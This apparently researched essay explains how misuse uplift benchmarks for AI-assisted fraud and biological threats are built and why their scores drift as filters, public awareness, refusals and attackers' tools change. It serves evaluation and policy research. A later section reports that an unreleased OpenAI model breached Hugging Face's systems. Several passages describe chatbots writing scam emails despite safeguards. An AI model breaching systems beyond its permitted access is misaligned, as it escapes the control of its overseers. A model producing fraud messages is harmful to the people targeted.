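# Keeping misuse uplift benchmarks meaningful as defenders and attackers adapt

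## What a misuse uplift benchmark measures and what makes it out of date

A misuse uplift benchmark is a test that estimates how much an AI model helps an attacker, and that researchers can repeat in the same form on different models. Uplift is the difference between an attacker's success with the model and without it, all else equal. For example, a model that writes flawless scam emails gives no uplift to a gang whose own emails already work just as well. Developers, government institutes and academic groups have run tests of this kind on biological threats, cyberattacks and fraud.

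*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of "uplift". The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute ties the term to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has applied it to the change from one model version to the next. For misuse, the most useful definition is the marginal increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026). Even under this definition, a model rarely has a single uplift figure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues for separate figures by type of user, since a lone novice, an organised group and a state laboratory start with very different abilities.

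### The path of one scam message

In 2025, Reuters reporters asked six chatbots to write emails that would deceive older people (republished by the insurance trade outlet Carrier Management, 2025). Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote one inviting retired people to learn about a fictitious charity called the Silver Hearts Foundation. An email like this has to get past several obstacles before anyone loses money.

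The first obstacle to misuse is the model itself, which may refuse. Safeguards are whatever developers build in to stop a model from helping with harm, including trained refusals and monitoring. In one investigation, Grok wrote a scam email when asked, adding a note that nobody should use it in the real world. The other five chatbots mostly refused when a request made the fraud plain, though all of them produced scam messages at some point. The same request sometimes drew a refusal in one session and a finished email in another, so the result of a test that tries each request only once depends partly on chance.

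The message must then get past a filter, which is software that blocks or flags suspicious messages before the target sees them. A blocked message can't deceive the target, however well the model wrote it. Microsoft (2025) reported in its *Digital Defense Report* that it screens 5 billion emails a day for malware and phishing (the use of deceptive messages to get people to reveal sensitive information or click on harmful links). BMO, a North American bank, told Reuters that it blocks between 150,000 and 200,000 phishing emails to its own employees each month.

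The target of a message that gets through either ignores it or acts on it. Reuters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, sent nine of the chatbots' emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. A click leads to a loss only if the target then hands over card details or money and the payment goes through. One volunteer, an 85-year-old retired physician, had entered his card details in a real scam the previous Christmas, but his bank stopped the $200 charge.

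Some invented numbers show how much the later steps matter. Suppose a fraudster sends 1,000 messages written by a model, the filter lets half of them through, and one reader in ten pays, which makes 50 victims. If the filter's maker then updates it so that only a fifth get through, the same messages make 20 victims, even though the model has not changed. Whether the uplift also falls depends on how the update affects messages that people write without the model.

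The 11% therefore doesn't measure uplift, because the test doesn't show how many volunteers would have clicked on emails written by a person. Carrier Management also gives a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of simulated scam emails to their own employees in 2024 and fooled 5.8% of them. The difference between the two figures doesn't show that AI nearly doubles a scammer's success, because the recipients were different people in different settings and the reporters had picked the emails that looked most persuasive.

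A fair comparison needs a control group, meaning the people or attempts within one study that do not get the AI model under test. It also needs a stated baseline, which is the reference point for the uplift, such as the tools of a given year. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run studies of this kind, distinguishes the two. Researchers use the control group to tell what the AI caused within one study, and they need the baseline to compare that study with another, or with a repeat of it two years later. The baseline is more likely to become outdated without anyone noticing.

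### Scored answers, access trials and field tests

The easiest way to gather evidence is to send a model a fixed set of requests and grade its replies for usefulness to a criminal. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models this way in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. Researchers can quickly rerun such a test on a new model. But no fraudster, filter or target takes part, so the grade doesn't measure what anyone could achieve with the replies. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly complain that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, ends once the output appears.

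In an access trial, researchers give some participants the AI model and withhold it from the rest, usually at random, then compare how well the two groups do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from a large biology trial of this kind. The research group Active Site had 153 novices work on basic laboratory tasks for eight weeks, one group with AI and the other with only the internet. The AI seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether participants completed all three core tasks.

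That result surprised most of the experts who had forecast it. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and anyone going by those scores alone would have expected novices with AI to do much better in the laboratory. The trial does not settle why they didn't. People may be slow to learn how to use the models (40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped), in which case the trial understates what practised users could do. Answering questions about laboratory work may also be a poor guide to doing it.

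In field tests, researchers send people messages or hold conversations with them, and record who clicks, replies or complies. The Reuters emails were a small field test, and *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a longer one, in which an AI agent and a human operator each spent seven days building trust with people who did not expect an AI. Field tests capture human reactions that no grader can reliably predict. But they often begin with a finished message, and in that case they don't measure how hard it was to get the model to write it.

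These methods measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks with those from laboratory trials. The same caution applies to fraud, where one study may report a grade on a six-point scale and another a click rate.

### Four things that move while the model stays the same

A misuse uplift score can go out of date even when the model's ability has not changed, because the result also depends on filters, people's awareness, refusals and whatever else attackers have available. This is easier to miss than the need to retest when a more capable model comes out.

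When a mail provider updates its filter to catch the style of AI-written scams, fewer of them reach inboxes and the measured uplift falls, even though the model writes them as well as before.

When targets learn to recognise a trick, fewer of them act on it, so a message that scored well last year scores badly now. The FBI warned the American public in December 2024 that criminals were using generative AI for fraud, and a warning like that could help the people it reaches recognise such tricks.

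Retraining a model to refuse more requests lowers its score on a test that counts usable answers, even if the model's underlying skill is intact. Google retrained its Gemini chatbot after Reuters told the company about the phishing email the chatbot had written. Developers do not always announce such changes. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was designing a cybersecurity study and had begun to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model", but no longer had access to the earlier version.

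The uplift from the model under test shrinks when attackers gain other tools, such as a free downloadable model or an AI feature in office software, because the model then adds less to what they could do without it. Total fraud may be rising even as the share due to any one model falls, so a drop in uplift is easy to misread as good news.

How far each change reaches depends on the kind of evidence.

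| What changes | Scored answers | Access trial | Field test on targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | No effect | Only if participants' messages must pass a filter | Strong effect if messages go through ordinary inboxes |
| People's awareness | Little effect | Only if real people respond to participants' work | Direct effect |
| Model refusals | Direct effect | Direct effect, sometimes midway through the study | Only if researchers generate new messages |
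| Attackers' other tools | Changes what counts as added help | Changes what the control group should have | Changes which messages make a fair comparison |

Benchmarks that score answers look the most stable because they don't involve filters or targets. For the same reason, their results wouldn't change if mail providers made their filters much stronger. A field test would register the improvement, but its result would mix the model's contribution with the strength of the filters at the time. Readers also can't correct an old score by guessing which way it has drifted, because better filters may have lowered the true figure while weaker refusals raised it.

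### Who relies on the scores, and how old ones mislead

Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. According to METR, a company typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and planned deployment, and four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. Regulators also depend on evaluations. Paskov and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, which requires them for the most advanced models, and to New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require public reporting of safety evaluations. The results can also help fraud teams at banks and mail providers decide how much to spend on filtering or staff training.

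All of these readers want to know about the present or the future, but a score describes the past. One of the interviewees complained that studies often blur how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they would do after a model had been out for a few years and they had got better at using it. Most studies measure how well people do today, although a release decision depends on how well they would do later.

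Treating an old score as current can cause a false alarm. A summary of Microsoft's 2025 report gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails against 12% for standard attempts, and presents this as a sign of how threats are evolving. The full report cites a November 2024 experiment for a related claim about the profits of automated phishing. If the click rates come from the same work, a fraud team that quotes them in December 2026 is describing emails and recipients from two years earlier. The real rate could be higher or lower by now. If it is lower, the team may spend money on the wrong defence, and developers who react to such numbers may make their models so strict that they refuse legitimate users, a problem METR raises for scientific questions.

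The opposite mistake is false reassurance, and the clearest case is in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) cites OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, in which 100 participants showed at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. It also cites a 2026 study in which novices with newer models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The two studies used different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure a trend. Anthropic's results on reconstructing a virus are a better comparison because the task stayed the same. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people with AI scored 1.32 times as high as people without it when using Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 times with Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5. All three models came out in 2025.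 Anthropic did not publish the number of participants, which makes the exact ratios hard to trust, but anyone still relying on the first figure at the end of that year would have been using one that was well out of date.

UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the institute's summary of the fourteen-model study, concludes that text-based models offer "limited practical assistance for fraud". That conclusion was reasonable for the models tested, the newest of which date from 2025, but it is weak evidence about the models fraudsters can use in December 2026. According to the full paper, the study's fixed prompts may not carry over to future models or new kinds of fraud.

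False reassurance is usually a worse mistake than a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue this and would design studies accordingly. How much worse it is depends on whether the developer can still act when the mistake is discovered. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later test shows more risk, and METR considers a few months of somewhat higher risk tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run, cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded.

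## Defining uplift when the defences also change

A good definition of uplift follows the steps of the attack. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends basing the measure on an explicit risk model, a description of how an attempt leads to harm. For a scam email, the simplest risk model is the email's path from the AI model through the filter to the target.

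### From success rates to uplift

An attacker without the model under test succeeds when a message gets past the filter and the target then acts on it:

unaided success = (share of messages past the filter) × (share of targets who act)

The second share counts only targets whose message got through. Acting can mean clicking, replying or paying, as long as the definition stays the same throughout a study.

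An attacker with the model gets a message from it on some requests and a refusal on others. After a refusal, the attacker can still write the message by hand or use another tool, so refused attempts succeed at the unaided rate and not at zero:

assisted success = (share of requests the model helps with) × (success of its messages) + (share refused) × (unaided success)

Uplift is assisted success minus unaided success. Refused attempts do equally well with and without the model, so they cancel out, and the formula shortens to:

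uplift = (share of requests the model helps with) × (success of its messages − unaided success)

The table applies this to one model at two dates, using invented numbers. Between those dates, the mail provider updates its filter, people become warier, and the developer tightens the model's safeguards.

| | Old defences | New defences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided messages that pass the filter | 30% | 20% |
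| Targets who act on them | 4% | 3% |
| Unaided success | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Requests the model helps with | 80% | 50% |
| Model's messages that pass the filter | 40% | 15% |
| Targets who act on them | 10% | 8% |
| Success of the model's messages | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Assisted success | 3.44% | 0.90% |
| Uplift (percentage points) | 2.24 | 0.30 |

With the old defences, assisted success is 0.80 × 4.0% plus 0.20 × 1.2%, or 3.44%. Subtracting the unaided 1.2% leaves an uplift of 2.24 points, or about 22 extra victims per 1,000 messages. With the new defences, the same calculation gives an uplift of 0.30 points, or 3 extra victims. The uplift has fallen by 87%, although the model's ability has not changed.

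Most of that fall comes from the filter and the warier public. Uplift would have dropped to 1.40 points if only the refusals had changed, and to 0.48 if only the filter and the public had changed. The new filter also blocks a much larger share of the model's messages than of the attacker's own, which narrows the gap between them.

Leaving out the attacker's fallback can badly distort the result. Suppose a researcher counted every refusal as a failed scam. With the new defences, assisted success would be 0.50 × 1.2%, or 0.6%, the same as unaided success, so uplift would appear to be zero. Yet half of all requests would still yield messages that work twice as well as the attacker's own. At a slightly higher refusal rate, the measured uplift would be negative, which would wrongly imply that giving scammers the model protects the public.

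*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by leaving refusals out. It assumes that attackers have full access to a model's abilities, because determined actors can currently get most of them, and suggests adding a factor for access once safeguards improve. In the short formula above, that factor is the share of requests the model helps with, and it applies only to the attacker's gain from the model.

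A study can report the gain with or without that factor. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* separates the effect of offering people AI access from the effect among those who use it, and recommends reporting both. In the scam example, the effect of access under the old defences is 2.24 points, while the effect on requests the model helps with is 2.80. A developer also needs the second figure to judge how much depends on its refusals, because the uplift would be 2.80 points if they stopped working. This assumes that refused requests are otherwise like accepted ones, which may well be false.

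Uplift can also be negative, when the model's messages do worse than the attacker's own. The same guidelines object to the word "uplift" because it suggests an improvement before anyone has measured one. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies, teams planning a biological attack with a model scored 0.94 times as high as teams without one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

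### Difference, ratio and cost per success

That 0.94 is the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, which Vaccaro and colleagues propose as the main measure of uplift. They argue that a ratio is easy to understand and has no units, so readers can compare studies that score accuracy, speed or quality. In the scam example, the ratio falls from 2.87 under the old defences to 1.5 under the new ones. The difference between performance with and without AI also falls, so the two measures agree on the direction in this example.

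The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a newer model comes out after the defences have improved. It helps with half of all requests, 25% of its messages pass the new filter, and 12% of the targets they reach act on them. Its messages therefore succeed 3.0% of the time, and assisted success is 1.8%, compared with 0.6% unaided. The difference has fallen from the older model's original 2.24 percentage points to 1.20, while the ratio has risen slightly from 2.87 to 3.0.

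The difference in success rates is better than the ratio for predicting harm, because multiplying the difference by the number of messages gives the number of extra victims. A ratio of 3 could mean an increase from one victim in a million messages to three in a million, or from one in ten to three in ten. Publishing both success rates is safest, since readers can then calculate either measure.

Ratios are also unreliable when unaided success is close to zero. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. The warning makes sense for a novice who could never have made a virus alone, but in a scam study an infinite ratio could easily be a fluke. If the true unaided success rate is 0.6% and the control group sends 200 messages, there is a 30% chance that none of them succeeds.

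The choice of measure also affects any threshold for concern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, counts uplift as material only if the difference is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the scale. That threshold may suit the paper's expert ratings of attack plans, but on a scale of scam success from 0 to 100%, it would exclude any increase under 10 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect. The older model under the old defences nearly triples the number of victims, but its effect is below both thresholds.

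Neither measure includes what an attack costs. Cost per success is the total spent on messages divided by the number that work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested five language models on phishing emails tailored to individual people and found that each email cost between 0.2 and 0.4 cents to generate. Suppose a message written by a person takes a dollar's worth of their time. If a model never refused but wrote no better than the scammer, both kinds of message would succeed 1.2% of the time. The difference would be zero and the ratio 1, but the cost per success would fall from $83 to about 33 cents, even at 0.4 cents per email.

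Refusals strongly affect this measure. In the worked example, nearly all the attacker's money goes on handwritten messages. When the new defences replace the old ones, the share of messages the attacker writes by hand rises from a fifth to a half, and the cost per victim rises more than ninefold, from about $6 to about $56. Assisted success falls by a factor of less than four.

These sums depend on a guessed wage, and a scam has costs beyond generating the text, such as addresses, accounts and ways of moving the money. Some savings are also hard to price. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* points out that language models could let a scam operation expand without the buildings full of workers that expose it to police raids. Cost per success is therefore best used to supplement the difference, with each assumed price stated.

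### Crossing models with defences

Measured as a difference, uplift fell from 2.24 points for the older model to 1.20 for the newer one. The models were tested against different defences, so these two results alone don't show that the newer model is weaker. To separate the effect of the model from that of the defences, researchers have to test each model against each set of defences.

Against the old defences, suppose that the newer model helps with 80% of requests, that 45% of its messages pass the filter, and that 13% of the targets they reach act on them. Its messages succeed 5.85% of the time, and its uplift is 0.80 × (5.85 − 1.2), or 3.72 points. That completes the set:

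| Uplift in percentage points | Old defences | New defences |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2.24 | 0.30 |
| Newer model | 3.72 | 1.20 |

The newer model gives 1.48 points more uplift than the older one against the old defences and 0.90 points more against the new ones. The new defences reduce the older model's uplift by 1.94 points and the newer model's by 2.52. Overall, uplift fell by 1.04 points because the defences improved more than the model did.

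Biologists have the same difficulty with parasites and their hosts. In *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, Koskella and Parr (2015) explain that if both sides keep adapting, infection rates between parasites and hosts from the same date may hardly change, because each side's adaptations offset the other's. They therefore ran a time-shift experiment, which pairs one side with its opponent from another date. They collected leaves from eight trees in an Oxfordshire park each month from June to September 2011, froze them, and exposed 768 bacterial samples from September to viruses from all four months. The September bacteria resisted the earlier viruses better than those of their own month, so the viruses had evidently been changing too.

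The September bacteria in that study might have looked more resistant only because early leaves held fewer viruses. In a second test, Koskella and Parr exposed July and September bacteria to the same July viruses, and the September bacteria still did better. Scam tests have a similar weakness. An old email may fail today because it mentions last year's tax deadline or links to a dead website, rather than because the filter has improved or people have grown warier. Having the old model write new messages avoids this problem.

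Researchers who evolve competing populations of simulated agents also test across dates. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) warns that an agent's score against its current rivals doesn't directly show how good it is, and measures progress against opponents from earlier and later generations. It also describes testing agents against opponents they have never faced, taken from a separate run of the experiment. For scams, the equivalent would be a filter from another mail provider. If the newer model does better against only one filter, its messages may happen to suit that filter.

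### Why the split depends on the order

Even with all four results, there is no single correct answer to how much of the change is due to the model, because the answer depends on which change is counted first. If the model improves first, it adds 1.48 points against weak defences, and the new defences then remove 2.52. If the defences improve first, they remove 1.94 points from the older model, and the newer model then adds 0.90. Both orders end at 1.20. The amounts differ because better messages add more harm when more of them get through, and a better filter prevents more harm when the messages it stops are more persuasive.

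Statisticians call this the index number problem. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) examined it in a standard method for splitting the gap between two groups into two parts. In one example, they asked whether differences in patients' condition on admission helped to explain why more men than women died in intensive care. Those differences raised men's expected death rate by 2.1 percentage points when women were the reference group and lowered it by 0.7 points when men were. The second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

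Such reversals were fairly common. Across 139 subsets of the patient data, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets when the researchers used simple linear regression, and in 76 when they used a large pretrained model. Far fewer reversals were statistically significant (2 and 19 at the 5% level), so noise may account for many of them. But Quintero and colleagues show mathematically that a reversal doesn't require small samples or a badly fitting model. They recommend always reporting both directions.

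The same could happen with scams. Suppose the mail provider had trained its new filter on the newer model's writing, so that the model's uplift against the new defences was 0.20 points instead of 1.20. Compared with the older model, the newer one would then add 1.48 points against the old defences and subtract 0.10 against the new ones. The average, 0.69, would make the newer model look moderately more dangerous and hide that the new filter had cancelled its advantage. Quintero and colleagues object to averaging for this reason.

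An alternative is to report the joint effect separately. In the original example, the better model alone adds 1.48 points, the better defences alone remove 1.94, and the joint effect removes a further 0.58. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) defends this approach with the example of instant coffee. A cup needs both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added last. The three-part split suits a benchmark, which has a natural starting date, but readers may find the third number hard to interpret.

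The order of the factors still matters when uplift is measured as a ratio. Murray and colleagues divide up the growth in cyber risk on a logarithmic scale, where each factor's share is the same in any order, because they treat risk as a pure product of factors. Assisted success is a sum, since refused attackers fall back on other means. In the scam example, the newer model multiplies the uplift ratio by 1.43 against the old defences and by 2.0 against the new ones. Its advantage is therefore greater against the new defences when measured as a ratio, but greater against the old ones when measured as a difference.

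Researchers can't separate the effect of the model from that of the defences using only the two same-date results. Adding the older model's result against the new defences gives one split, 0.90 and 1.94, but doesn't show how much that split depends on which change is counted first. To find that out, researchers also need the fourth result, the newer model against the old defences.

Researchers can get the third result fairly easily if they keep a frozen reference model, which they re-run unchanged at every test date. The fourth is harder because some old defences can't be restored. A mail provider can archive an old filter, but nobody can return the public's awareness to what it was two years ago. Developers also train many refusals into the model itself, so they can't simply give a new model its predecessor's refusals. For many benchmarks, researchers will have to use only three results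 or estimate the fourth, and they should report which they did.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives success per message and ignores how many messages an attacker sends. Murray and colleagues treat these separately. Their "efficacy uplift" is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and their "volume uplift" is the same ratio for total attacks, which is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes. Among their nine cyberattack scenarios, the estimated growth in volume was largest for phishing by amateurs and for a type of data theft. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for all but one scenario, so these results are better evidence that volume matters than of how much it grows.

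Refusals can also matter less at high volume. Suppose that under the new defences a gang sends 1,000 handwritten messages and finds 6 victims. With the model, it needs only one accepted request, because it can use the reply as a template for 10,000 messages. At a 1.2% success rate, those messages find 120 victims. The formula treats half of the attempts as refused, but the refusal rate hardly affects this campaign. A study should therefore state whether it counts messages or campaigns.

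The formula also leaves out losses per victim. A model that persuaded no more people but made each lose ten times as much would have an uplift of zero. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which examines whether AI models will run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace, scores each conversation by what happened to the victim's money. Multiplying success by the average loss would bring the formula closer to actual harm, but the average is hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues suspect that a few enormous losses make up much of the damage from cyberattacks, and a field test with a hundred volunteers would probably miss such losses. Many victims also never report what they lost. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that, allowing for unreported losses, fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

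New kinds of scam may not fit the formula. Researchers have already built voice agents that carry out common phone scams from start to finish, and email filters don't screen phone calls. Romance-baiting scammers spend weeks or months building trust before they take significant sums, so researchers can learn little about these scams from the share of targets who act on one message. For an attack that nobody carries out today, Murray and colleagues note that the starting numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. Researchers then have to estimate absolute numbers because there is no existing activity to scale up.

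Even for ordinary email, multiplying the two shares gives the wrong success rate if researchers measure them on different messages. Suppose half of a scammer's emails are blunt and half are subtle. The filter passes 10% of the blunt ones and 70% of the subtle ones, while 20% of people would act on a blunt email and 5% on a subtle one. The averages are 40% and 12.5%, which multiply to 5%. The true success rate is 2.75%, because the filter removes most of the emails that people would have fallen for. A field test that delivers messages straight to volunteers will produce the 12.5% figure, so researchers have to send the messages through the filter first and test people only on those that pass.

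In longer scams, each step depends on the attacker's decision to continue. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* studies AI agents that pose as victims to gather information about scammers. In its analysis, a scammer moves to the next stage only when confident enough that the other person is a real victim worth the effort. If decoys became common, scammers might give up on some real targets too, which would lower success at the later stages even if the model, the filter and the public's awareness stayed the same.

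## Choosing what to compare the AI-assisted attacker with

An attacker without the model under test still has other tools, so the size of the uplift depends on which tools the comparison allows. Suppose scammers succeed in 18% of their attempts with a new model. They would succeed in 4% with only the tools of 2021, and in 12% with the mix of tools they use today, which already includes some AI. If they all switched to the best model that anyone can download, they would succeed in 16%. All four rates come from tests against the same filters and kinds of target.

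| Baseline | Success without the new model | Uplift (percentage points) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: tools of 2021 | 4% | 14 | How much more can scammers do than before chatbots? |
| Current: today's mixture of tools | 12% | 6 | How many more victims will there be if scammers adopt this model now? |
| Next-best tool: best open model | 16% | 2 | How much would it help to withhold this one model? |

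The same model adds 140, 60 or 20 victims per 1,000 attempts, depending on the baseline. All three figures are correct, so a developer could quote the 20 to reassure people and a critic could quote the 140 to alarm them. Some phishing results even change sign with the baseline.

Researchers have not settled on a standard comparison. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025, discussing 16 studies, and heard that control groups vary widely. Some get only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others can consult human experts or use alternative software. Even "no AI" doesn't describe a definite set of tools. One interviewee gave the example of research on Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers already had software that completed their lines of code before Copilot came out.

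Paskov and colleagues treat the baseline as a separate choice from the control group, because a study can have a flawless control group and still leave readers unsure what its uplift is measured against.

### Fixing the baseline at 2021

The best-known fixed baseline is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling AI capabilities that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. Because 2021 was the last full year before ChatGPT, the baseline is roughly a world without chatbots.

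The framework uses that date for only some of its thresholds. It measures AI's contribution to AI research against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. Its cybersecurity thresholds describe tasks without naming a year, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". These tasks get harder as defences improve. The framework excludes ordinary fraud because the harm is too small, so a scam benchmark could borrow the idea of a fixed year but would have to set its own threshold.

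The main advantage of a fixed baseline is that nobody can lower the measured risk by waiting. A model that exceeds the threshold still exceeds it after ten rivals have released something similar. Outsiders can also check whether a company has kept to its own standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) argues similarly that companies should state explicitly how much risk they will accept, because a stated limit makes any later weakening visible. The paper scores the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, and every company got less than 25% for defining such limits.

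A fixed baseline suits yes-or-no decisions about safeguards. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it treated the product as High in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give meaningful help. To make a decision like that, a company needs to know roughly whether its model helps attackers much more than the resources available before chatbots did, not what every rival product can do.

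OpenAI has kept the 2021 reference point so far, although the framework around it is changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, repeats the 2021 wording in the middle of its three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The lowest tier compares the model with "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no date. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so the two tiers may have different baselines.

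Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces the revision but focuses on monitoring, alignment and security during training, and doesn't mention the 2021 comparison. OpenAI still used the 2025 wording of the cyber threshold when it assessed its Astra model for release in September. No replacement framework appears to have come out since.

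The 2021 baseline becomes less useful every year. Someone planning a scam in December 2026 already has better tools than those of 2021, so the 14 points in the example greatly overstate what one more release would change. A fixed baseline also stops distinguishing between models once they are all far above it. If the threshold for concern were 10 points, both the new model (14 points) and the open model that scammers already have (12 points) would cross it.

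The old toolkit is also hard to recreate. Researchers can archive a translation program or a set of email templates, but they can't restore the search results of 2021 or easily find participants who have never learned anything from a chatbot. They will probably give the control group today's internet and forbid AI. That group could do better than scammers did in 2021 because the web now has more to copy from. It could also do worse if people are out of practice at working without AI.

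A fixed baseline holds only the attacker's tools constant. Filters and targets keep changing, so the old toolkit's success rate can change too. Suppose the 2021 tools succeeded 6% of the time when researchers first tested them but succeed 4% of the time against today's defences, while an attacker using the new model succeeds 18% of the time. The uplift is 14 points, but subtracting the archived 6% gives 12 because it compares an attacker facing old defences with one facing new ones. Researchers therefore have to rerun the old toolkit at every test date, which adds to the expense of using a fixed baseline.

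### Moving the baseline with attackers' tools

A current baseline compares the AI-assisted attacker with attackers who use today's tools. It suits anyone who has to forecast, such as a bank deciding how many fraud investigators to hire. If scammers switch from today's tools to the new model, the bank should expect 60 more victims per 1,000 attempts, whatever scammers were using five years ago. Paskov and colleagues warn that an old baseline becomes unrealistic as open models improve and AI spreads through everyday software.

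It is hard to find out which tools attackers use. The 12% in the example is an average. Suppose half of today's attempts use older tools, which succeed 8% of the time, and half use the best open model, which succeeds 16% of the time. If the open model's true share were three-quarters, the average would be 14%, and the new model's uplift would fall from 6 points to 4. Researchers can't rely on surveys of criminals, so they have to estimate these shares from seized equipment, developers' reports of misuse and the messages that victims pass on. Benchmark developers should publish the estimated shares with their results, so that others can recalculate the uplift when they have better evidence.

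A moving baseline can also hide a large rise in harm. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point obscure a big change in what AI can do. The table shows how this could happen with scams if defences stay the same and each new model gradually becomes one of scammers' ordinary tools.

| Test date | Success with newest model | Success with current tools | Success with 2021 tools | Uplift over current tools | Uplift over 2021 tools |
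|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 4% | 4% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Second | 14% | 8% | 4% | 6 points | 10 points |
| Third | 18% | 12% | 4% | 6 points | 14 points |

Over this period, the success rate of scams made with the newest model rose from one in ten to nearly one in five. Someone who saw only the uplift over current tools would have concluded at each date that nothing had changed.

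Developers can unintentionally make this worse, because attackers can use their earlier models. A company that releases a small upgrade every month will show less uplift per release than one that makes the same total improvement in a single annual release. A developer could largely remove this advantage by comparing each model with the tools available a year earlier, or by leaving its own recent models out of the baseline. Leaving them out makes most sense when the company runs those models on its own servers and could still withdraw them.

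### Counting only what rivals don't already offer

A developer deciding whether to withhold a model has good reason to ask what attackers would use instead. If scammers can download something nearly as good, withholding the new model denies it to every honest user and prevents at most 20 scams per 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's framework acknowledges that if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the risk to the world rises and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it.

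That reasoning depends on attackers switching. Those who still use older tools succeed 8% of the time, and they may be people who would never install an open model but would use a polished chatbot. The new model would raise their success rate to 18%, a gain of 10 points. The 2-point figure is right only for scammers who already use the best alternative or would move to it if the new model were unavailable. It also requires that the alternative not disappear. An open model that people have already downloaded will remain available, but a rival's hosted chatbot may start refusing scam requests next month.

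The next-best-tool baseline is also the hardest to measure against. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need roughly 75 attempts per group to tell an 18% success rate from 4%, about 550 to tell it from 12%, and about 5,500 to tell it from 16%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. Each participant can make several attempts, but one person's attempts tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. A small study that finds no significant uplift over a rival's model may therefore have missed a real uplift.

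A more serious objection is that every developer can reason this way. If two companies are each about to release a model with an 18% success rate, each can argue that its own release changes nothing, because scammers will soon have the other company's model. Each argument holds as long as the other company goes ahead. But together the two releases raise the success rate of the best tool available to scammers from 16% to 18%, which wouldn't happen if both companies held back.

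Stelling and colleagues raise this concern about real policies. They found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they argue that this could let standards weaken collectively over time. They studied the text of the policies, so their evidence shows that the policies allow this weakening, not that it has happened. The concern is more than theoretical, though, because they also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific between versions without a clear justification.

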